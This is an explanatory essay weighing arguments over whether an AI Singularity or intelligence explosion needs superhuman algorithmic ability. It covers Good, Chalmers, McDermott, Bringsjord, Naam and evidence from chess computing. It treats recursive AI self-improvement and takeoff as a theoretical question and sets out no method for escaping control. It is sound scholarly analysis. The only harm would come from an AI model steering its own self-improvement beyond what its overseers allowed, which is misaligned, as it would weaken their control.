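# Does the Singularity require AI to surpass humans on algorithmic tasks?

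## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence changes the world so quickly that people can no longer predict or steer events. Writers have argued since the 1960s about whether it could happen. One objection comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much work they take to solve. Many useful problems become impractical to solve as they grow, for both people and computers. Some critics infer that a machine smarter than any human would face the same limits and change the world relatively little.

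The independent writer Gwern Branwen disputes that inference in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, and asks near the end whether a Singularity can happen only if AIs surpass humans on particular algorithmic tasks. An algorithmic task is a well-specified computational problem, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, whose difficulty one can measure by the number of steps needed to solve it. Branwen thinks a Singularity is unlikely to require this, and gives whole brain emulation as a counterexample. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. Emulated people would have no new ability to solve hard problems, but there could be billions of them.

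Branwen's "only if" concerns whether superhuman algorithmic performance is necessary for a Singularity. Whether it would be sufficient is a separate question. The answers to both depend on what "Singularity" and "surpass" mean, and writers use each word in several ways.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic case for a runaway in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in a few steps:

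1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines are better designers in their turn, and an "intelligence explosion" follows that leaves human intelligence far behind.

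The paper's abstract draws the consequence that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, on principles that Good did not try to guess.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills a small gap between the third step and the fourth. As he reconstructs the reasoning, humans designed the first such machine, so it lies within the range of what human designers can achieve. A designer better than any human can go beyond that range, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the next machine. This reasoning does not determine how large each improvement is.

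The word "surpass" comes from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, where it covers everything the human mind does. His argument, however, relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that did this better than every engineer would set off an intelligence explosion even if it had no feeling for poetry. Beating everyone at planning delivery routes would not be enough if the machine could do nothing else. Good also argued only that ultraintelligence would be sufficient for an explosion, which does not show that it is necessary.

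Later authors start the process at a lower level of intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define the intelligence explosion as a chain of events that begins with human-level AI and leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Machines therefore overtake humans partway through the process, and the step that needs explaining is the one from AI to AI+. Good seems to have thought this step was small. Branwen reports his speculation that if a human-level machine is possible at all, one above human level could be built for twice the cost.

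The scheme assumes that different minds fit on a single scale of intelligence, which Chalmers grants is open to question. It also treats speed separately from intelligence, so a mind that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent.

### Three senses of "Singularity"

In the strict sense, borrowed from mathematics, a singularity is growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that takes two years to design a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor also needs two years of its own thinking time to design the next machine, but at double speed that takes one calendar year. The generation after that needs six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so the model produces infinitely many generations in that time. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics, as now understood, rule out continuing the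 series indefinitely.

Ordinary exponential growth never behaves this way. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, Ed Felten gave the example of a bank balance that grows by 1% a year. It doubles in about 70 years and takes another 70 to double again. For a literal singularity, the doubling time must shrink to zero, and Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that of machine intelligence. He also wrote that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that human population had done so for a long stretch of history, as its growth rate rose from about 0.001% to 1% a year. Christiano agreed that such growth must eventually end, but thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates rose greatly first.

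In Chalmers's terms, the core sense of "Singularity" is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far above human intelligence in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one. Intelligence does not have to become infinite, and the rise can level off at some physical limit.

In a loose sense, the Singularity is change so fast that old expectations fail. The best-known statement of this sense is in Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described "a point where our models must be discarded". Branwen compares this kind of Singularity to a runaway train, which escapes its operators without ever approaching the speed of light. Vinge himself also required superhuman intelligence, which he called the essence of the Singularity. He thought that progress without it would bring only a glut of technical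 riches.

Which sense of "Singularity" is meant settles part of Branwen's question before any evidence is considered. An intelligence explosion ends, by definition, with minds far above the human level, so machines must surpass humans at some point, though not necessarily at the start. The loose sense does not require this, and a few billion emulated people of ordinary ability might be enough. Branwen's counterexample works best in the loose sense. A critic who means an intelligence explosion could accept everything Branwen says about emulations and still ask where the higher intelligence would come from.

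### How hard problems grow

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. Four cities allow only three routes. With one city fixed as the start, the other three can follow in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, but each route appears twice because a driver can take it in either direction. For n cities, the same reasoning gives (n − 1)!/2 routes, where (n − 1)! is the product of every whole number from n − 1 down to 1.

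William Cook's *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman* applies the formula to a 1962 Procter & Gamble contest that offered $10,000 for the shortest tour of 33 American locations. Cook imagines running the search on IBM's Roadrunner, the top-ranked supercomputer of 2009, which performed 1,457 trillion operations a second. He generously assumes that it could check one route per operation. On the same assumptions, smaller and larger tours compare as follows.

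| Cities | Possible routes | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | under a billionth of a second |
| 10 | 181,440 | under a billionth of a second |
| 15 | about 44 billion | 30 millionths of a second |
| 20 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 42 seconds |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6.7 years |
| 33 | 1.3 × 10³⁵ | 2.9 trillion years |

Cook gives 28 trillion years for the last case, but dividing his route count by his figure for the machine's speed yields about a tenth of that. Either time is far longer than the age of the universe, about 14 billion years. Adding one city to a list of n multiplies the number of routes by n, so a computer a thousand times as fast as Roadrunner could handle not quite two more cities in the same time.

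Checking every route is the crudest method. In 1962 Richard Bellman applied dynamic programming, which solves small pieces of the tour, stores the best answer for each and builds the whole tour from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, this cut the work for n cities from something proportional to n! to n² × 2ⁿ. For 33 cities that is about 9 trillion steps, which Roadrunner could do in under a hundredth of a second if each step were one operation. But the work still grows exponentially, slightly more than doubling with each extra city. At 100 cities the machine would need about 280 billion years.

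Complexity theorists draw their main line between growth of this kind and growth by a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, which they call polynomial. Cook shows how far apart the two lie for a computer that does a billion operations a second. With n at 100, an n³ method finishes in a thousandth of a second and a 2ⁿ method in 40 trillion years. The class P contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains those for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If someone hands over a route and says that it is shorter than 100 miles, adding up the distances settles the matter, so the question "is there a route under 100 miles?" belongs to NP. (The letters stand for "non-deterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is in NP as well.)

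A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, can be quickly translated into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm that solves every case of it exactly. Most researchers believe that none exists. This would follow from P ≠ NP, the unproved statement that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm.

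All of this concerns the worst case, meaning the largest number of steps an algorithm takes on any arrangement of n cities. The problem is easy if the cities lie on a circle, because the shortest tour goes round it. Realistic maps fall between these extremes in difficulty. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson, of the RAND Corporation, found the shortest tour of 49 American cities by hand in a few weeks and proved that no shorter one existed. The record is now 85,900 points, in a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories. The program Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Neither result conflicts with NP-hardness, which implies only that, if P ≠ NP, no single method can solve every case exactly in polynomial time.

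Polynomial time is also a rough guide to practice because some problems that can be solved in polynomial time would still take too long to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theorists class a problem as feasible even if its best algorithm needs n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could carry out for most inputs.

### Four readings of "surpass"

With these terms in hand, the phrase "surpass humans on algorithmic tasks" comes apart into at least four claims.

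In the strongest sense, surpassing humans on algorithmic tasks means efficiently solving a class of problem that humans cannot, for instance by finding a polynomial-time algorithm for the travelling salesman problem. If P ≠ NP, no conventional computer will ever do this, however intelligent the program it runs, and a Singularity that depended on it would never come. The argument from complexity is strongest here, but only if a Singularity does depend on such a feat, which Branwen denies. Unconventional hardware can change which problems are efficiently solvable. A quantum computer could factor large numbers in polynomial time using Shor's algorithm, but humans with a quantum computer could run the algorithm just as well as an AI could.

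A weaker claim is that AIs would solve larger instances of the same problems. Computers passed unaided humans on this measure decades ago. People solved a 49-city tour by hand, and by 2006 a computer had solved one with 85,900 points. No Singularity followed, so solving larger instances is not sufficient by itself, at least on this problem. The claim also doesn't specify whether AIs are being compared with unaided humans or with humans who use computers. Cook and his colleagues used a computer to solve the 85,900-point tour, so an AI that ran the same software would only match them.

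Designing better algorithms is a different skill from running them. Bellman's method cut the time needed to solve a 33-city tour from trillions of years to a fraction of a second, though the travelling salesman problem remained NP-hard. Of the four readings, the one about designing algorithms is closest to the key step in Good's argument, because an AI itself consists largely of algorithms. In 2010, Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle to human-level AI than hardware, because researchers still had to find the right algorithms. If he was right, an AI that was better than people at finding them could build a better successor without overcoming any limit set by complexity theory.

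The broadest reading is Good's own, in which the machine surpasses humans at every intellectual task. Those tasks include algorithm design and many that nobody can specify as computational problems, such as choosing which research question deserves a year's work. This reading still does not imply the strongest one, which requires a fast exact method for NP-hard problems. A machine could outdo every human at everything humans do and still lack such a method, because humans have none either.

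### Routes that do not need harder problems

Those who doubt that the Singularity requires superhuman algorithmic performance usually have in mind paths to rapid change that do not depend on solving harder computational problems than humans can. These can be called non-computational routes, and they include copying, speed and coordination. Copying means running the same mind on more hardware, so that one good researcher becomes a million. Speed means running a mind faster, so that a year of thinking fits into a week. Coordination means organising many minds to do together what none of them could do alone.

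The label is a little misleading, since the AIs on these routes run on computers, all their thinking is computation, and a million copies need a million copies' worth of hardware. The label also doesn't refer to the physicist Roger Penrose's view that the human brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies to Penrose that engineers could in principle build machines that exploit the same processes. The routes above depend only on human-level AI being possible, not on what brains are made of.

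Two of the three are old ideas. Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a fast-growing population of artificial researchers in a 1985 article that also set out the argument for a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster machines. Chalmers also holds that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each logically happen without the other. Whether a mind surpasses a human just by being faster depends partly on definitions. Vinge calls a mind that is merely fast "weakly" superhuman, while on Chalmers's definitions the added speed does not make it more intelligent. The amount the faster mind gets done in a year is the same under either definition.

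Besides superhumanly intelligent computers, Vinge's essay lists large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users could reasonably be called superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. These are alternatives to building an AI, but they all still end in minds above the human level. Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely much easier than building AI from scratch because, he argued, the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

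## The argument that mathematics rules out endless self-improvement

On the strongest reading of "surpass", AIs would have to efficiently solve a class of problems that humans cannot. The AI researchers Drew McDermott and Selmer Bringsjord, both replying to David Chalmers, argued that an intelligence explosion requires this or an even greater feat, and that theorems about computation are an obstacle to it. Their objections depend on the details of Chalmers's argument.

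### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In 2010 Chalmers set out the argument in three premises, using his three levels of machine intelligence:

1. There will be AI (human level) before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (above any human) soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (far above any human) soon after.

If all three premises are true, AI++ will exist before too long. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is slower than many advocates of the Singularity predicted. He also qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

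Chalmers had two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. By 2012 Chalmers was relying mainly on emulation, partly because human intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Our existence doesn't show that such luck is common, because anyone who discusses the question must live where it occurred.

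The step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", which Chalmers defined as one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, since beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. Gwern Branwen's billions of emulated people might therefore transform the world without exceeding human intelligence, but they would need another method to reach AI+. Chalmers expected that emulations running fast or in large clusters would help find one. He thought that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were all likely to be extendible.

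Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction to get from AI+ to AI++. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that whenever one designer is more intelligent than another by δ, the best machine it can build is more intelligent than the other's best by at least δ. The best machine AI₁ can build, AI₂, is then at least δ above the best AI₀ could build. Since AI₀ built AI₁, AI₂ must also be at least δ above AI₁. The same reasoning gives AI₃, AI₄ and so on, and enough steps of this size lead to AI++.

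Chalmers called the supposition in this argument the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a series that starts at the human level reaches AI++, taken here to mean 100 times human intelligence, in 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. That series never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

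Chalmers gave a version of the intelligence explosion argument that does not assume intelligence is one measurable thing, which some people doubt. It needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. One of his examples is programming ability. If a machine programs better than people do, and can write programs that are better programmers still, then programming ability explodes. Abilities that correlate with it, perhaps including some kinds of reasoning, rise too. On this version, superhuman performance at a single algorithmic skill would be enough to start an explosion. It is uncertain which other capacities would follow, though Chalmers found it more plausible that the ability to do science would follow than the ability to be happy.

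### McDermott's theorem

In *Theorem (informal statement): There are no "extendible methods" in David Chalmers's sense*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) argued that no extendible method exists unless P = NP. To prove this, he defined "extendible" precisely, using NP-complete problems. A problem is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. One example is deciding whether a list of cities has a route under a given length.

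Muehlhauser and Salamon summarise McDermott's definition of an extendible method. Each step produces an improved program, which must solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems of a certain size in an NP-complete class. That size grows polynomially with the number of steps.

Such a method would imply P = NP. Suppose that the program from step k can quickly handle any list of k cities, and that each improvement step takes only polynomial time. Anyone with a list of 500 cities could then run 500 improvement steps and give the list to the resulting program. For n cities, this would take n quick steps and one quick solution, which is still polynomial in total. The method would therefore be a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, so P would equal NP. If P ≠ NP, no method can meet McDermott's definition.

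Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true but objected to the definition. They replied that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Travelling salesman software illustrates the difference between the two standards. It has long outperformed unaided people by a wide margin, yet no known program solves every case in polynomial time. The methods improved enormously without being extendible in McDermott's sense.

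Muehlhauser wrote in an online discussion that he had sent this reply to McDermott, who agreed with it. This account is second-hand and comes from the other side of the debate, but the reply is sound either way, because Chalmers's definition of an extendible method does not require solving every case of a problem. Muehlhauser and Salamon also noted that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's article after a miscommunication between him and the editors, and they recommended a corrected version on his Yale web page. When another participant asked whether their reply answered the whole article, Muehlhauser said it did not and referred to Chalmers's own answer for the rest.

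### Whether improvement has to be endless

In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), McDermott also raised objections that do not depend on P and NP. One was that a series of improvements can go on for ever and still approach a limit, if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this, because each machine in the series must exceed its creator by at least δ. This resolves only the logical point, because the definitions do not show that improvements would stay that large. The proportionality thesis asserts that they would.

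McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that no single method was likely to lead all the way from AI to AI++, but he had relied on extendibility only for the step from AI to AI+, for which a small, finite extension is enough. More intelligent systems would then think of better methods. Chalmers compared the process to moving through hilly country. Someone who takes only small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, whereas a more intelligent designer might leap to a higher one.

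P ≠ NP does little to rule out a finite amount of improvement, even on algorithmic tasks. It concerns how the work grows as problems become larger without limit, so it implies nothing about a fixed range of problems, such as finding the shortest tours of up to 1,000 American towns. There are finitely many of those, so in principle a program could look up every answer in a table, though the table would be far too large to build. Such problems can still be too hard to solve in practice, but P ≠ NP does not specify any level of intelligence, human or otherwise, at which self-improvement would have to stop.

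McDermott's less formal doubts are harder to dismiss. Uziel Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to the journal issue, reports that McDermott questioned whether direct programming, artificial evolution and hardware were extendible. He thought breakthroughs in hardware design were discontinuous and unpredictable. If so, AI+ might follow AI only after a long pause, which would contradict Chalmers's premise that it will come "soon after" but would not make AI+ impossible. However, the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. The unpredictability of breakthroughs evidently did not prevent fifty years of growth, though it might do so in future.

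By the end, Chalmers and McDermott disagreed less than the word "theorem" suggests. According to Chalmers, McDermott allowed for hundreds of AI+ systems and thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed to sustain a civilisation were also the maximum possible, but he doubted AI++. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument for AI++, but he thought it very unlikely that evolution had come close to the limits of what computation allows. Even if it had, he added, speed and numbers alone might produce something close to AI++.

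### Bringsjord's argument about levels of machine

Other critics have argued that a designer cannot create a mind better than its own. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander held that people could design a machine more intelligent than humans only if they had complete knowledge of themselves and a complete psychology of human thought. Chalmers replied that engineers might emulate a brain by brute force and understand it later, and that machine learning and artificial evolution could reach intelligence by routes quite unlike the human one.

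Bringsjord's version relies on a theorem about Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and nothing more. There are well-defined problems that neither can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this correctly for every program. A hypothetical machine that could do so would be "super-Turing".

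Bringsjord, who directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer, called the Singularity "a mathematical impossibility" in an interview for Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022). He said that a machine at one level in the hierarchy of computing machines cannot create a machine at a higher one, whereas in Good's scenario the machines at each level create the smarter machines at the next.

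Suppose an ordinary computer wrote a program that solved the halting problem. The computer could then solve the problem itself by running the program, but Turing proved that no ordinary computer can solve it. More generally, a computer can compute anything that a program it writes can compute, because it can run that program. So if the machines in Chalmers's series are programs and the first is at the Turing level, none of the later ones can exceed that level.

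Bringsjord concluded that such machines could gain only speed, and that speed is not intelligence. Chalmers agrees that the two are separate, but his main reply is that a system's computational level does not determine its intelligence. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be Turing-level systems, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is close to the top of the range possible for Turing-level systems, so AI+ and AI++ could both fit within it.

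Bringsjord's choice between a higher level and mere speed also leaves out better algorithms. For example, Bellman's method for the travelling salesman problem greatly reduced the work required without faster hardware. Bringsjord came close to making this point elsewhere in the interview, when he criticised forecasts based on computing speed on the grounds that the hard part is working out what processes the hardware should run. An AI that worked out better processes would become more capable while remaining a Turing-level machine.

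Chalmers next replies that the theorem covers only what a machine can "create" from its internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs, and that a machine able to act on the physical world has more to work with. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI could send ordinary, computable instructions to robots or laboratory equipment, which could build a super-Turing device out of those processes. This route would be literally non-computational, unlike copying, speed and coordination, which all take place on ordinary computers. It is also much more speculative, because physicists have not established that any such process exists. Quantum computers would not count as super-Turing devices, because although they can solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could solve the same ones.

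Bringsjord also argued that humans are super-Turing while AI is not, so AI can never even reach the human level. In the interview he defended this by pointing out that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, although an algorithm must be finite. But the proofs mathematicians write about infinite sets are finite strings of symbols, and computers can check them. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord has elsewhere appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some philosophers infer that people must be more than machines because they can see that these statements are true. Chalmers thinks such arguments fail. A common objection is that people can see that the statements are true only if they know the system is consistent, which they often do not.

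Chalmers saw little reason why AI would have to stay below humans, even if humans were super-Turing. He answered Penrose that engineers could try to build machines that use whatever natural process gives people the extra power, and the same answer applies here. Bringsjord simply assumed that they could not. Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 2022 he said that no machine could turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story, or solve and explain a newly invented puzzle about apples and prime numbers. Language models now do both routinely. He also said that AI had never made a meaningful contribution to mathematics, but it now has. Successes like these cannot prove that all human thought is algorithmic, but they leave less reason to doubt it.

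### The proportionality thesis

Neither theorem refutes Chalmers's argument, but its most important assumption, the proportionality thesis, remains unproved. Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it. Awret does credit Aleksander with suggesting that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity.

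A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parallel that shows why the thesis needs its own support. A superteacher would be someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The steps match Good's almost exactly, yet few people would expect the explosion. Chalmers pointed out that nobody knows how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better than another need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the human brain may also cause diminishing returns. An advocate of the intelligence explosion can answer that AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the brain they are working on. That is a reason to expect better returns from designing AI, but it does not show that the returns are proportionate.

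Chalmers noted that the argument needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of AI that people can build, one value of δ, and as many generations as it takes to reach AI++, perhaps 100. Someone still has to identify the right kind of AI. Chalmers mentioned one theoretical example of a self-improving system, the "Gödel machine" of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Nobody had implemented one by 2010, and Chalmers saw large practical obstacles to using such machines as a path to AI.

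Whether this gap makes the argument unreasonable to believe depends on the standard of proof. Bringsjord (2011) defended the view that belief in the Singularity is a matter of faith. In his account, a strict rationalist requires a proof of such a claim, and a moderate one requires at least one "evident" argument for it. Chalmers's argument is not a proof, and it is hardly evident, because its main assumption is in doubt. But the same standards apply to the claim that the Singularity is impossible, and Bringsjord's theorem does not meet them because it concerns computational levels rather than intelligence as people ordinarily understand it.

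Later writers have looked for evidence instead of proof. Thorstad analysed two main arguments for an intelligence explosion, one of them Chalmers's, and according to the Global Priorities Institute found neither particularly strong. The institute notes that if intelligence had grown as fast as transistor density, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which they plainly did not. This bears on the proportionality thesis only indirectly, because it concerns how much performance people get from more hardware, while the thesis concerns how much better designs become when the designer is more intelligent.

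Defenders have also narrowed the claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, a response to recent philosophical critics, defines the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress that begins once AI systems can contribute to AI research. It distinguishes a strong version from a weak one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI fully automated AI research, and concludes from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and accelerate progress significantly. That conclusion depends on rates of return that researchers can try to measure, and it does not require every gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in design capacity.

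## The argument from diminishing returns, and the replies to it

A softer objection is that machines may be able to improve themselves, but this won't lead to an explosion because each round of improvement is harder than the last. The same effort would yield less and less, and progress would soon slow to a crawl. Whether that is right depends on how fast the difficulty rises, and critics have mostly looked for the answer in other fields, such as chemistry and computer chess.

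### Naam's calculation

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI raises itself to godlike intelligence almost at once. His main reason was that doubling the size of most interesting problems more than doubles the work of solving them. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still use approximations for molecules with more than a few electrons because the exact equations are too hard to be worth solving. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations take work proportional to the square of the system's size.

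Naam then supposed, by analogy, that designing minds is like this. Building a mind of intelligence I takes effort proportional to I². Give the whole human team an intelligence of 1, and suppose that it has built an AI of intelligence 2. That took 2² = 4 units of effort, so a designer of intelligence 1 supplies 4 units in one design period. The AI is twice as capable and supplies 8, enough for a successor of √8, or 2.83. The successor supplies 11.3 units, enough for a mind of 3.36. The general rule is:

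next intelligence = 2 × √(current intelligence)

The series continues with 3.67, 3.83 and 3.91 and approaches 4, the level at which the formula gives no further gain (2 × √4 = 4). The first gain is 41% (Naam rounds it to 40%), the second 19% and the third 9%. The AI doubles its original intelligence, and Naam concludes that this is "not a takeoff".

Naam's original post, from early 2014, had a different figure. As Gwern Branwen quotes it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an AI of intelligence 2 could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". The number probably came from √2, which is 1.41, or about 70% of 2. That would be right if a team of intelligence 1 could build only a mind of intelligence 1, but this team had already built one of intelligence 2. Branwen objected that no AI would have to settle for a worse successor, since it could copy itself. The objection was fair, but it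 doesn't apply to the current text because Naam has corrected the figure.

Branwen's other objections still apply, including that a process can level off far above the human level and still matter. Naam's unit of intelligence is the entire team, which he thinks would include tens of thousands of people or more. A ceiling of 4 therefore means an AI four times as capable as all its makers together. Naam does not expect the first smarter-than-human AI to come anywhere near its makers as a group, so his example favors the other side. But his calculation does not show that the end point would be modest.

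The ceiling also depends heavily on the exponent. If the effort is proportional to I^p, the rule becomes 2 × (current intelligence)^(1/p), and the ceiling is 2^(p/(p − 1)).

| Effort to build a mind of intelligence I | The two minds after 2 | Ceiling, if each AI starts afresh | Growth over time t, if AIs build on earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4, 8 | none | exponential |
| I^1.1 | 3.76, 6.66 | 2,048 | like t¹⁰ |
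| I^1.5 | 3.17, 4.32 | 8 | like t² |
| I² | 2.83, 3.36 | 4 | linear |
| I³ | 2.52, 2.72 | 2.83 | like √t |

Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, charted several such cases, and Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. That is correct if a takeoff means endless growth, but with an exponent of 1.1 the AIs would pass 1,000 times the team's intelligence in about 25 generations, which most people would call a takeoff. Nobody has measured the exponent for designing minds, and it can't be inferred from the figure for simulating molecules.

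The last column of the table removes another of Naam's assumptions, that each AI designs its successor from scratch within a fixed period. Engineers usually build on their predecessors' work. If the AI of intelligence 2 adds its own 8 units of effort to the 4 already spent, the total of 12 is enough to design a mind of intelligence 3.46. The next minds reach 5.09, 6.80 and 8.57, with each period adding nearly 2. Intelligence no longer has a ceiling, but it grows only linearly, so there is still no explosion.

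The forum post *Why AI may not foom* (to "foom" is to undergo a hard takeoff) models AI progress as a series of improvements, sorted so that the best value for effort comes first and grouped into tiers that each double the quality of the AI's software. The doubling time stays steady if each tier is about twice as hard as the one before, because the AI doing the work is also twice as good. If the difficulty more than doubles, growth is slower than exponential. On Naam's assumption of squares, each doubling is four times as hard as the last, so it takes twice as long.

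Another post, *The AI explosion might never happen*, states the condition as a threshold for the returns to software research on a fixed stock of hardware. Above the threshold, software improves faster and faster until the returns worsen. If returns are below it, the result is a "software fizzle" in which each doubling takes longer than the last, although a growing stock of hardware could still speed up progress. Branwen likewise complains that Naam holds resources fixed. One can describe the same curve as a shrinking gain from each unit of computing or as a growing amount of resources needed for each doubling, and an AI might be able to supply those resources by adding machines or copies of itself.

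Some people who expect a Singularity accept Naam's conclusion about a hard takeoff. The writer William Hertling added a practical reason for it in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He imagined a first AI that fills 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. Each idea needs 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else has got worse. The tests would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, if run one after another, and an AI that large could not run many of them at once. Hertling still expected a takeoff, but a slower one, as computers became cheaper and the AI spread.

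### Evidence from chess and other fields

In a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Ed Felten looked for data on returns by plotting the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. The programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially.

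Felten supposed that a machine's success at designing better machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, and that its rate of improvement is proportional to that logarithm. A machine of intelligence 1,000 would then improve only three times as fast as a machine of intelligence 10, since their logarithms are 3 and 1. Over time T, intelligence would grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Unlike Naam's series, it would never level off, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

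He found it "very plausible" that the returns in machine design would diminish as they do in chess, but he did not claim to know this. He called it a question in computational complexity theory, a field in which he has worked. He concluded more firmly that Good had no right to call an explosion "unquestionable", and that believers in the Singularity have the burden of proof.

In chess, at least, returns diminish because programs choose moves partly by looking ahead, and the number of possible futures multiplies with every move. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) illustrate this in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. If each player always has 10 options, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means evaluating a million, a hundred times as many.

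Thompson and colleagues collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, during which the programs' computing power grew about a hundred million times. Each tenfold increase came with a gain of 242 Elo points. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had estimated a similar gain of 200 points when planning its hardware. The researchers found the same pattern in four other fields. Ten times the computing power came with 246 more Elo points in the board game Go, three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate, and 6.7 more points out of 100 on a test of predicted protein shapes. In oil exploration the gain varied by company. BP's rate of successful drilling rose by 43 percentage points, a gain that could not occur three times in a row because the rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

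In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) concludes that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear growth in performance on tasks that need intelligence. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. He invites anyone who thinks these are the wrong measures to supply others that show consistent exponential gains, and says nobody had done so when he wrote.

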